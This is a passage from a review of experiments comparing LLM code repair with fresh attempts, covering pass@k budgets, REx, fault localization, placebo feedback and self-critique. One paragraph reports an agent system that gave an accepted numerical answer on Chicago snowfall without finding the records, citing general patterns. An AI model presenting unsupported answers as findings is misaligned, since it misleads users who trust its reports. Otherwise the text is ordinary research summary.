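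"Losing capability" is a doubtful description of this result. In the example where the model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance on the rest, the first attempt solves 30% of all the problems. The second solves 17% of those remaining, and the third 8%. Effectiveness drops by more than 70% because fewer of the remaining problems are ones the model can solve, even though the model is as good as it was at the start. The formula also starts from the first program, before any debugging, so the difference between writing code and repairing it counts as decay.

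Their second experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Nine models again had six attempts per problem, but at a point calculated from the decay curve, the researchers discarded the conversation and had the model start over from the problem statement. They tried two such points for each model, and 16 of the 18 results were better than those from continuous debugging. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6% to 82.3%. Starting over would not have helped if only impossible problems had remained. The paper gives no margins of error, and several of the gains amount to one or two problems, but the larger gains suggest that some models had become stuck on a bad approach.

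### Lucky tasks and stuck runs

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, shows more clearly which failures get repaired. It tests GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, an extended version of MBPP, and the introductory and competition problems of APPS, in Python and Java. Each model wrote five initial programs per task, and each failed program went through up to ten rounds of repair.

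A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another of the first five programs for the same task had passed. Recovery correlated more strongly with whether any of those five had passed (0.71) than with the share of tests the failed program itself had passed (0.31). Chen and colleagues had found that most of the programs they repaired were nearly right, but here it mattered more whether the model could solve the task at all. Many recoveries therefore happened on tasks where a fresh attempt also had a good chance of passing, so the comparison doesn't show how many of them needed the feedback.

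The first retry brought 53% of the total gain in individual tests passed. By then, the runs that eventually succeeded were already 46 percentage points ahead of the others.

Among runs that never recovered, about 38% produced the same wrong program for all ten attempts when the model saw only the current critique, and about 49% did when it saw the full history of earlier attempts. The history didn't improve recovery overall, and on the competition problems it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points. A long record of failures may make the model repeat the same solution, which would also explain why discarding the conversation helped in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment. On any problem the model has some chance of solving, ten independent attempts without feedback are more likely to succeed than a stuck run, which tests only one program.

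### When the messages must have helped

Some gains are too large for repeated guessing to explain. For a given first score, independent attempts do best when every problem is equally hard, as in the example that reached 83% instead of 49.5%. With a first score of p, n attempts without feedback should therefore solve at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the problems, apart from chance variation. This limit is too high to be useful for most of Arimbur's results, because with a first score of 67%, five guesses could in principle reach more than 99%. It is much more informative when a model's first score is near zero.

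In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation*, Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues (2026) tested models on ABAP, the programming language of SAP's business software. Little public ABAP code is available for models to learn from. They adapted the 164 HumanEval problems, added 16 database tasks, and ran each model ten times on every task. After a failure, the model received the message from SAP's compiler or the unit tests, for up to five rounds.

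| Model | First program | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Ceiling for six guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 58.7 | 77.1 | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1 | 52.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4 | 26.3 | 46.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 20.8 | 0.0 |

The last column is calculated from the first scores and is not part of the study. One passage in the paper gives GPT-5 a second-round score of 52.78%, but that figure belongs to Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.3 70B failed all 1,800 of its first attempts but eventually solved about a fifth of the tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did more than five times as well as it could have by guessing. The messages almost certainly gave both models something they lacked. GPT-5 beat its ceiling for guessing by a smaller margin. Claude Sonnet 4 did not beat its own, so its result could in principle have come from guessing,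 though the ceiling is generous because the tasks differ in difficulty.

Feedback probably helps so much here because about 85% of GPT-5's errors were violations of ABAP's syntax, and a compiler can identify the line at fault. Scores were still rising in the fifth round, by 2.9 points for GPT-5 and 4.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, so three rounds are not always enough when each message may reveal only the next mistake. But after five rounds, these two models had solved most tasks either in more than 90% of runs or in hardly any, which suggests that messages about syntax helped little when the models couldn't work out a task's logic.

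Feedback can also fail completely. Codestral-22B scored zero in every round because it mixed explanations into its code and didn't mark the code off as instructed. Five rounds of error messages didn't fix this formatting, which Wallraven and colleagues consider a bigger problem than the code itself.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a similar benefit in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. The system writes formal specifications and programs, and revises rejected parts for up to 18 rounds at a time. On hard problems, 22.1% passed without repair and 95.7% with it. As with ABAP, repair mostly corrected errors in using the language. The most common cause of repair rounds was incorrect use of Lean's mathematical library, at 29.7%, while only 3.1% of rounds dealt with failed test cases.

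### Which errors models repair

In Arimbur's HumanEval trials, the models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program uses a name it never defined, and 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but returns the wrong output. The message for a name error gives the missing name, but a wrong output doesn't show where the fault is. Assertion errors were also the most common for all seven models. On MBPP the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors, which fits the suspicion that the error messages there revealed missing requirements.

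Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, broke down repairs by error type on 32 problems from the practice site LeetCode that their models had failed most often. They allowed ten attempts each in Python and Java, and counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more tests, even if it still failed some. By this looser standard, the models fixed about 34% of wrong answers and 20% of programs that ran too slowly.

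The only feedback on a slow program was that it had exceeded the time limit and needed a faster algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs for one problem about paths in a tree, and all ten were too slow. Nine of them passed 99.56% of the tests.

When a program gave a wrong answer, the feedback included the failed test, which can be much more useful than only reporting the failure. On a problem about making the numbers in a list equal at the lowest cost, OpenAI's o4-mini first checked too few target values. In the first failed test, the correct cost was 118 but the program returned 122, so the model added more targets. In the second, the correct cost was 90 but the program returned 144. The model then checked all five candidate values every time, instead of only under certain conditions, and solved the problem on its third attempt.

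Zhang and Kothari also compared reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with models that answer more directly. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over the ten attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two retries. The reasoning models fixed 52–60% of their wrong answers, and the other models fixed 24–31%.

They attribute this to better use of feedback, but the reasoning models were also better at writing programs without it. On the wider set of 450 problems, o4-mini solved 89% in Python at the first attempt and GPT-4.1-mini 76%. A model with a better chance on each try will keep gaining for longer even if it ignores the feedback. The fix rates exaggerate the difference further, because a problem that a model never solves can add ten failures to the count, while one it solves quickly adds one or two. The choice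 of problems also matters, because DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 in the earlier trial, and some of those failures were probably bad luck that any second attempt could have reversed.

### Repair without a stopping test

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them in 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Some of the programs were correct and some were not. The models saw only the current code, with no record of earlier changes and no test results to protect a correct program from being changed.

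In this loop a round can do harm. If s is the share of programs that are correct, α the chance of repairing a wrong one and β the chance of breaking a correct one, the share after the next round is

s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α

Stopping when a program first passes its tests sets β to zero, which is why the cumulative scores in the other studies never fall. Without that rule, β, the rate at which working programs were broken, was often higher than the repair rate. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit at a time, it broke working programs in 29% of rounds in runs that began with correct code. In runs that began with faulty code, it repaired failing programs in only 2% of rounds. When it rewrote the whole file, the breakage rate fell to 17% and the repair rate rose to 10%.

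In many runs, the model ended up repeatedly adding and removing the same change. Some of these runs alternated indefinitely between a correct program and an incorrect one. A loop that stopped the first time the tests passed would have recorded those runs as successful repairs.

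## Experiments comparing repair with fresh attempts at equal cost

Each round of repair gives the model another try, so a fair comparison is with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute and can be run on the same tests.

### What an equal budget means

The usual score for fresh attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. If a model writes 50 programs for a problem and 5 of them pass, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@20 is about 93%. A repair loop that writes 20 programs and succeeds 80% of the time is well above that pass@1 but below the pass@20, which allows the same number of programs.

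Olausson and colleagues extended this measure to repair, which they describe as a tree. The problem statement is the root. The model writes n_p first programs, and each one that fails gets n_fr repairs, each consisting of an explanation of the failure and a revised program. The tree holds at most

k = n_p + n_p · n_fr

programs, and its rival is pass@k with the same k. Ten first programs with one repair each make 20 programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each make 22.

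This count doesn't include the explanations. A second measure, pass@t, relates the expected share of problems solved to the expected number of tokens, the word fragments a model generates. If a program takes 300 tokens and an explanation 150, ten programs with one repair each use up to 7,500 tokens. That is enough for 25 fresh programs, whereas the first count allows only 20. Pass@t still doesn't include the tokens in the prompt, which is longer for a repair because it contains the failed program.

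On a single problem, a repair is better than a fresh attempt of the same cost if it is more likely to pass. Over a whole benchmark, the pass rate that repairs must beat is lower than the model's first score, because the problems left after a failure are harder than average. In the earlier example of a model with a 60% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, the first score is 30%, but a fresh attempt after a failure passes only 17% of the time, so repairs need to pass more often than that.

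### Repair trees with GPT-4 and two weaker models

Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta, on HumanEval and 300 random APPS problems. For each problem, they built one large tree of 50 initial programs and their repairs, then randomly drew 1,000 smaller trees from it to estimate the score for each combination of initial-program and repair counts.

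On APPS, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems when it wrote ten programs and tried one repair of each than when it made 20 fresh attempts. With two programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh attempts. With the best combination of programs and repairs, it solved 8% more than with an equal number of fresh attempts.

The other results were just as mixed. Code Llama gained up to 10% on HumanEval, while GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly everything there, gained at most 3%. On APPS, GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of first programs. Generating more first programs consistently improved repair relative to fresh attempts, but generating more repairs per program was seldom worth the extra computation. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a wider choice of first programs makes it more likely that one of them is nearly right.

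It is hard to predict where repair will beat fresh attempts, because both succeed less often on harder problems. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory APPS problems and 8.6% on competition problems. GPT-3.5's largest relative gain from repair, 34%, came on competition problems, where it rarely succeeded without repair. Its first programs passed about equally often on introductory APPS problems and on HumanEval, yet repair helped only on HumanEval.

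These trends held when cost was measured in tokens instead of programs. Repair did somewhat worse when the system debugged each program before starting another, as a person using a chatbot might. The difference was clearest where the model already had a good chance of succeeding.

The repair loop could use the full test suite that determined the final score. The comparison is fair because the same suite was used to select among the fresh attempts. But it also meant that for every wrong program, the model received an error message or a failing input with its expected output. With only a few visible tests, many wrong programs would pass them all, and the model would have no failure to explain.

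### Better explanations, better repairs

Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations were limiting repair, so they had stronger models write the explanations. Code Llama's repairs on HumanEval passed 9.1% of the time with its own explanations, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. On APPS, the pass rate of GPT-3.5's repairs rose from 4.7% to 11.5% when GPT-4 wrote the explanations. In every pairing, repair with the stronger model's explanations beat both self-repair and the same number of fresh attempts by the weaker model.

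That is good evidence that the explanation was the main limit on repair. It doesn't show that having GPT-4 write the explanation saves money, because the budget counts programs and doesn't include GPT-4's higher price. Someone with access to GPT-4 could also have it write the program.

More of GPT-4's repairs passed when people explained the errors than when GPT-4 explained them itself. Fifteen graduate students and one machine-learning engineer explained what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, two people per program. For each program, GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each person's explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed.

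| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

The researchers read all 160 explanations and found obvious errors in 32 of the 80 by GPT-4 and 7 of the 80 by people. One task was to name the winner of an election, defined as the candidate with more votes than any other. GPT-4's program required more than half of all votes, so a leader with 4 of the 11 votes didn't win. Its explanation recommended also accepting a candidate with exactly half of the votes, which would not have fixed the error.

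People expressed uncertainty in seven explanations, while GPT-4 never did. People also proposed large changes slightly more often, 23 times compared with 18 for GPT-4. Only two of the human explanations contained code, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying a solution.

The participants saw the error message and both of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own. The 52.6% is therefore what a person can achieve when given the model's diagnosis, and the study didn't record how long that took. Twenty-eight of the 40 programs were for introductory problems, so the overall figures mostly describe easy tasks.

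Whether repair succeeded could depend on which explanation was used. For one introductory program, all 25 repairs were correct from each of two explanations, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, while none were correct from GPT-4's other explanation or a second person's. On a fixed budget, asking for a second explanation may therefore help more than writing more repairs from the first. That would fit the main experiment, where extra repairs helped little.

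### Editing only the suspicious lines

A repair doesn't have to produce a whole new program. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, cites experiments by İşcan in which fresh attempts could match repair with feedback in small models, and asks whether a small edit in the right place would do better. The study gave each failed program three treatments, with 16 attempts at each:

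- Fresh attempt. The model writes a new program without seeing the failed one.
- Targeted edit. Software removes the most suspicious lines, and the model fills the gap using the code before and after it.
- Random edit. The model fills a gap of the same length elsewhere in the program, which shows whether the location matters or any small edit would do.

Jha measured suspicion with the Ochiai formula, which looks at the tests that run each line ℓ:

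s(ℓ) = n_f(ℓ) / √(N_f · [n_f(ℓ) + n_p(ℓ)])

Here N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f(ℓ) and n_p(ℓ) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run line ℓ. Suppose two tests fail and six pass. A line that only the two failing tests run scores 2/√(2·2) = 1, and a line that all eight run scores 2/√(2·8) = 0.5. If every test runs every line, all lines score the same and the formula doesn't help locate the bug.

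Two Qwen models from Alibaba and one Gemma model from Google, each with 26 to 32 billion parameters, produced 488 failed programs on problems from LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The last two are versions of older benchmarks with many extra tests. With only the tests that a deployed system would have, the formula could pick out lines in 44 of the 488 programs (9.0%). The largest obstacle was that 212 programs passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. Revealing the extra tests raised the number from 44 to 177. The main comparison uses these 177 programs, so the targeted edits had better information than they would in practice.

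They still lost heavily. Fresh attempts solved 40 problems that targeted edits didn't, and targeted edits solved 3 that fresh attempts didn't.

| | Fresh attempt | Targeted edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 10.1% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Attempts that left the program unchanged | 10.2% | 48.9% | 41.4% |
| Different programs per attempt | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Changed programs that passed | 11.3% | 8.5% | 1.9% |

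In 48.9% of targeted edits, the model wrote back exactly the code that the software had removed. The surrounding lines came from the same failed program and strongly suggested the same faulty code. Copying doesn't fully explain why targeted edits did worse than fresh attempts, because fresh attempts did better even among programs that had changed. Widening the typical gap from one line to five cut exact copying to under 5%, but targeted edits still did worse.

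Fresh attempts clearly beat targeted edits for both Qwen models, and the result was stronger for a model from the French company Mistral that Jha added later. With the Mistral model, fresh attempts solved 25 problems that targeted edits missed, and targeted edits solved none that fresh attempts missed. Gemma showed no clear difference. Among the 44 programs with suspicious lines under ordinary visible tests, fresh attempts led 10 to 2, but these were too few cases to be sure of a difference. Targeted edits clearly beat random edits only when Jha pooled the three models, so the evidence that the location of an edit matters is weaker than the evidence for starting again.

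A targeted edit takes 21.7 generated tokens on average, against 371.1 for a fresh program, so 16 edits use slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt. Those 16 edits solved 6.8% of the problems, while one fresh attempt solved 10.1% and 16 fresh attempts solved 27.8%. The first edit is more effective per token than a fresh attempt, because it has more than a third of the chance of success with about 6% of the tokens, but further edits mostly repeat it. Trying one or two edits before a fresh start might therefore be sensible, though Jha didn't test that policy and the token counts leave out the prompt, which contains the whole program for an edit.

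The experiment provides little evidence about explanations. The test results determined where the gap would be, but the model received no error message or explanation of the failure when it filled the gap. Self-Debugging and Olausson's loop let the model rewrite the whole program, so the 40-to-3 result applies to a more restrictive kind of repair than theirs.

### When a targeted change beats starting again

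Jha cites a contrary result from *Repair or Resample?* (2026). Luan, Yu and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three systems that all used the same DeepSeek model. In each system, several language-model agents share a task, such as finding information on websites or changing something on them.

One method monitors a run for problems such as an agent repeating itself or ignoring a requirement. When it detects one, it restores the run up to that point from a recording, adds an instruction about the problem and lets the agents continue. One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 6.90% for up to three complete reruns without guidance. Intervening once at a random step repaired 3.73%, so restoring part of a run wasn't enough by itself.

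General advice did worse than plain rerunning. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.29% in three attempts, and comments from a separate critic repaired 3.73%. A rerun could also succeed without fixing the fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The system didn't find the weather records with any method, but one rerun produced the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns.

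The result probably differs from Jha's because the two methods let the model change different amounts. An intervention lets the agents redo everything after the chosen step, while a targeted edit keeps the code on both sides of a small gap. In a separate part of the study, human annotators marked where each failure began, and in 71% of runs only two or three recorded events came before that point. If the automatic detector stopped runs at similar places, many interventions were close to fresh starts with a useful warning.

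The budgets also aren't directly comparable. One intervention takes fewer attempts than three reruns, but the detector uses a language model to check each step, and the headline comparison leaves out those model calls. The trial tested interventions only on runs that had failed, so it can't show how often a false alarm would disrupt a run that was going well. The tasks also weren't programming problems, and an agent that has gone wrong on a website may be easier to redirect than a faulty algorithm is to fix.

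### Policies that choose between repairing and restarting

A system can choose between repair and a fresh attempt as it works. Adnan and Kuhn had their models start over at a point fixed for each model. REx, the method described by Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, instead lets the system choose again after every attempt.

The *REx* project page illustrates the choice with two programs, one that passes 80% of the tests and one that passes 60%. The 80% program is the natural one to repair first. If the repaired version passes none of the tests, the system could repair the 80% program again, switch to the 60% program, repair the new version or write another program from scratch.

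This resembles a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, known as a bandit problem. Repairing a program is like playing one machine, except that every play adds a new machine. REx gives each program a probability distribution for the chance that its next repair will succeed:

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Here h is the share of tests that the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and C sets the weight of the test results. The system draws a random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. Under this rule, called Thompson sampling, an option's chance of being picked equals its chance of being the best one.

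With C = 20, a program that passes 80% of the tests starts with an average of 17/22, or 0.77, and one that passes 60% starts at 13/22, or 0.59. After seven failed repairs, the first program's average falls to 17/29, just below the second's 13/22. These averages are for ranking programs and are far too optimistic as forecasts.

REx treats a fresh attempt as the repair of an empty program, with the distribution Beta(1, 1 + N), where N is the number of failed fresh attempts so far. After one failure the average is 0.33, but the distribution is wide, so it occasionally produces a high draw and REx may start again even when a promising program is available. A program that passes no tests has a starting average of 1/22, or about 0.045, so if the first attempt produces one, REx will probably start again.

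Tang and colleagues compared REx with three simpler strategies: always repairing the best program so far, expanding every branch evenly, and repairing a fixed number of first programs in turn. With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many model calls as the best earlier method on competition-level APPS problems, but saved no calls on introductory ones. With up to 300 calls per problem, it solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives. All three simpler strategies also use repair, so the comparison mainly shows how to organise repairs, not how much better repair is than fresh attempts alone.

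Tang and colleagues also found that starting with fewer first programs could work better on APPS, which seems to contradict Olausson and colleagues. But Tang's group used a budget several times larger, and their strategies could repair a program more than once, so each first program had more chances to lead to a correct one. A policy that adapts to the problem doesn't need the number of first programs to be set in advance.

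*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that an ordinary repair loop already approximates Thompson sampling, because models learn from software histories in which failed attempts precede a working solution. The evidence for this is indirect, and some runs in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* produced the same wrong program ten times, which is hard to reconcile with Thompson sampling because it should become less likely to choose an option each time that option fails.

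The share of tests passed is a crude guide to how close a program is to working, because a program can fail half its tests through one wrong character or a hopeless approach. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, CodeTriage, to predict how many more repairs a program would need after a proposed edit. It uses the test output, the diagnosis and the edit to make this prediction before the larger model writes the code.

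CodeTriage needed 11.5 revised programs on average to find a fix. The best policy based on pass rates and search history needed 14.6, and choosing at random needed 16.5. When the researchers trained CodeTriage without the text of the diagnosis, test output and edits, its average on a separate set of problems rose from 11.8 to 17.1. A written diagnosis can therefore help a system choose which repair to try, even if the same text wouldn't help a model write the repair.

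The advantage was much smaller with eleven other repair models. With up to 16 revisions, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and REx 83.8%. These trials always began from a given program and did not allow fresh starts. The main trial also included only programs that had a fix within four successive repairs, so it excluded cases where giving up on a program would have been right.

### Do models debug or rewrite?

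A repair that rewrites most of the program is close to a fresh attempt. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how much code models change when they repair a program. It uses language models to insert bugs into correct programs, so the lines that need fixing are known. Besides running tests, it scores each repair on precision and recall. Precision is the share of changed lines that the fix required, with a small allowance for longer fixes. Recall is the share of bugs that the model fixed. If one line is wrong and the model changes ten lines, including that one, recall can be 100% while precision is 10%.

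The table gives percentages for some of the models. All had instructions to change as little as possible.

| Bugs and model | Programs passing all tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line, GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 39.7 | 71.7 |
| Single-line, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 81.4 |
| Multi-line, GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 60.9 | 83.0 |
| Multi-line, Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
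| Multi-line, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1 | 77.8 | 85.6 |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, but well over half of the lines that GPT-5.1-Codex changed didn't need changing. Gemini 3.1 Pro combined a high pass rate with high precision, so a model can pass the tests often without so much unnecessary rewriting.

Without the instruction to make small changes, precision fell for every model tested, to below 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Allowing three more attempts raised pass rates but not precision, with or without test results and error messages. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision with this feedback. The researchers conclude that models often respond to a failed test by rewriting more code instead of using the test to find the fault, as a programmer would.

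"Rewriting" covers a range of behaviour, though. In a sample of repairs that passed the tests but changed too much, 66.8% of the edits altered correct blocks of code and 7.8% replaced the whole solution. The benchmark also uses bugs inserted into otherwise correct programs, so a small fix always exists. When a model builds its own program around the wrong algorithm, a large rewrite may be the right repair.

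### Conditions that favour each choice

Fresh attempts do better when a model's first programs are poor and its repairs tend to stay close to them. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* tested this on MBPP+ with up to eight retries. Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the problems with fresh attempts and 68.8% when it was given its failed program and the test output. The fresh attempts also used about half as many output tokens (63,000 against 129,000). With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 82.0% and 81.0%, too close to tell which method was better.

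A model that saw its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh attempts. Larger models copied about as much, but copying hurt their results less, presumably because their first programs were better. Across six model versions from two families, those with higher first scores were hurt less by seeing the failed program (a correlation of 0.96). Six points are too few to establish a general law, but they are consistent with Arimbur's HumanEval comparison, in which repair matched or beat fresh attempts for all but the smallest of four models and used 11–54% fewer tokens.

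Repair does better than fresh attempts when the feedback gives the model information it could hardly guess. Compiler messages did this in the ABAP trials for models that almost never succeeded at first, as did human explanations of GPT-4's mistakes. It also helps if the failed program is nearly right and the model is free to change whatever the fix requires.

The choice between repair and a fresh attempt also depends on the size of the program. Rewriting a ten-line function takes a few hundred tokens, and nobody has to review what changed. In an established codebase, rewriting the whole program is rarely an option, and unnecessary changes give reviewers more to read and can break working features. Starting again there usually means discarding a failed patch and returning to the original code, which may still be better than repairing the patch.

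A repair loop that starts only when a visible test fails will never repair a program that passes them all but is still wrong, as 212 of Jha's 488 were. More fresh attempts don't solve this on their own, because no failed test shows that the first program was wrong, and the system needs some other way to choose among the programs that pass.

When failures are visible and the budget allows around 20 short programs, the evidence favours writing several different first programs and repairing each about once. With hundreds of model calls, a policy like REx can keep repairing a promising program and return to fresh attempts as those repairs fail.

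## Experiments on which part of the feedback helps

After a failure, a model usually receives a message with several parts. For the second-largest request, the message might contain the failed program (`sorted(xs)[-2]`), the test result (5 on [5, 5, 3] instead of 3), an explanation of the mistake, and an instruction to write a corrected version. If the next program passes, any of these parts, or just the extra try, could be the reason. Researchers can separate these effects by changing one part of the message at a time.

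### Failed code, test results and a placebo

Extra text in a prompt can help a small model almost regardless of its content. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary*, İşcan (2026) gave Alibaba's 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder long instructions to treat each program as a scientific hypothesis and try to refute it. Given eight tries per problem, the model solved 56.7% of HumanEval+ with the instructions and 34.8% without them. But it also solved 56.7% when given only the instructions' section headings, and 54.3% when given general programming advice of the same length. A fair test of feedback therefore needs a placebo, which is text that looks like feedback but contains no information about the failure.

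İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used such a placebo to take a repair message apart. Three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters worked on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The study treats each combination of a problem and a model as one unit, and it includes only units where eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. There were 512 of these. After a cap of 60 for each model and benchmark, and one exclusion for an overlong prompt, 290 remained. For each unit, the model wrote four new programs under each of five treatments:

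- Fresh attempt. The model sees only the problem statement.
- Bare code. The model sees its best failed program so far and the instruction "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution."
- Facts only. The model sees up to six failed tests, written out with their values, but not the program that failed them.
- Code and facts. The model sees the failed program, the tests it failed and the retry instruction.
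- Placebo. The model sees the same failed program and instruction, but a generic requirement replaces each failed test. The number of bullet points stays the same, and none of them mentions anything from the task.

A unit counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. The table includes a sixth treatment, from a follow-up, that added the retry instruction to a fresh attempt.

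| Treatment | Average prompt length (characters) | Units solved, of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 406 | 26 |
| Code and facts | 1,483 | 26 |
| Fresh attempt with retry instruction | 478 | 23 |
| Facts only | 655 | 15 |
| Placebo | 1,476 | 11 |
| Bare code | 1,290 | 8 |

Fresh attempts solved 25 units that bare code didn't and missed 7 that bare code solved, a net gain of 18. An earlier run on the same units gave the same net gain. Adding the facts to the code recovered the whole loss, solving a net 18 more units than bare code. Code with facts also solved a net 15 more units than the placebo.

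The retry instruction alone did little or no harm, so the harm came from adding the failed code. The code also made the prompt much longer, and İşcan did not separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length. Length can't explain everything, because the prompt with both code and facts was the longest and tied for the best result. It is less clear why facts alone did worse than a fresh attempt, since they were correct information about the task. Perhaps almost any addition distracts models this small.

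Code and facts and fresh attempts each solved 26 units, but only 6 units were solved by both methods. Two runs of the same method can also solve quite different sets when each unit has a low chance of success, so the small overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the two methods suit different problems.

The advantage of code and facts over the placebo is less certain than it looks. On a separate sample of 60 units, the result reversed: the placebo solved three units that code and facts didn't, while code and facts solved one that the placebo didn't. Four units are too few to settle much, but a later test also failed to confirm the benefit. İşcan had noticed that code and facts did best when the failed program already passed at least a third of the visible tests. On 109 such units, they solved 10 more than fresh attempts did. With newly written programs for 69 such units, they solved 6 more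 than fresh attempts but only 1 more than the placebo. Feedback that listed the program's actual outputs and exceptions also solved only one more unit than its placebo. The evidence that bare failed code hurts these models is fairly strong, but it is much less certain that the facts, rather than the form of the message, undid the harm.

There are good reasons to expect different results from large models. A repair loop normally starts after one failure, but here a weak model had already failed eight times on each unit. Stronger models may also start from better programs. On the 159 units where the best failed program passed no visible tests, code and facts solved 8 fewer than fresh attempts. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, seeing a failed program also harmed models less when their first scores were higher. A larger model may also be better at working out what a failed test implies.

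### Critiques without test results

The model can also write the feedback itself, without running anything. In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues found that models were poor at correcting their reasoning without an outside signal. İşcan, reviewing this work, notes that such revisions can even lower accuracy. Huang's co-authors Xinyun Chen and Denny Zhou had also developed Self-Debugging.

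In Self-Refine, another method from 2023, a model alternates between critiquing its own output and revising it. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares one round of Self-Refine with one round of Self-Debugging on seven models and three Python benchmarks. Both methods started from the same first program, so luck in the first attempt could not favour either.

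| Method | Combinations that improved | Unchanged | Got worse | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debugging | 16 | 5 | 0 | +9.57 points |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 1 | 16 | −8.07 points |

Self-Refine repaired some programs, but it often broke more than it fixed, and it used more tokens. Self-Debugging rarely broke a correct program. These results show that a second try isn't enough when the model can't reliably tell whether its program needs one. The gains and losses are relative to the first program, so they don't show whether Self-Debugging would beat a fresh attempt. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the test details from the effect of being told that the program failed. In the 2023 experiments, that message alone raised Codex's MBPP score by about seven points.

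*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how models acting as critics on LiveCodeBench reported nonexistent faults in correct programs, and the revising model then introduced real bugs in response. A smaller critic model, intended to save money, reported more nonexistent faults, which led to so many extra rounds that the total cost rose.

According to that paper, Self-Refine is effective for matters of style, such as readability. The evidence for this is also weak. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that in the original readability trial, GPT-4 judged what share of a program's variables had suitable names, and nobody checked whether the rewritten programs still worked. The version without refinement also made fewer calls to the model. In another trial the review describes, a Self-Refine prompt meant to improve efficiency made Code Llama's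 programs slower.

The outside signal can also come from tools other than unit tests. In one trial the review describes, five open models received a list of the security weaknesses that an automatic detector had found in their code. After three rounds, a higher share of the programs was secure.

Small models seem to be particularly bad at judging their own work. In İşcan's first study, the 0.5-billion-parameter model chose the best of its eight programs for each problem. Its choices were correct 25.6% of the time, about the same as choosing at random, and it picked the program at the same position in the list 60% of the time. In *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, İşcan (2026) then tried 26 ways of selecting, checking or repairing small models' programs. None did better than taking the first program that passed the visible tests.

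A more forgiving method of extracting code from DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's output raised the number of HumanEval+ problems it solved from 29 to 41, without the model writing any new programs. For example, the method could rename a function from `Add` to `add` to match the test.

There is less evidence about self-critique in the best recent models. İşcan found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95.7% of HumanEval+ with the instructions to attack its own programs, 95.1% without them and 96.9% with the placebo. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, and the starting score of 95% left little room for improvement.

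### Stopping when a program passes

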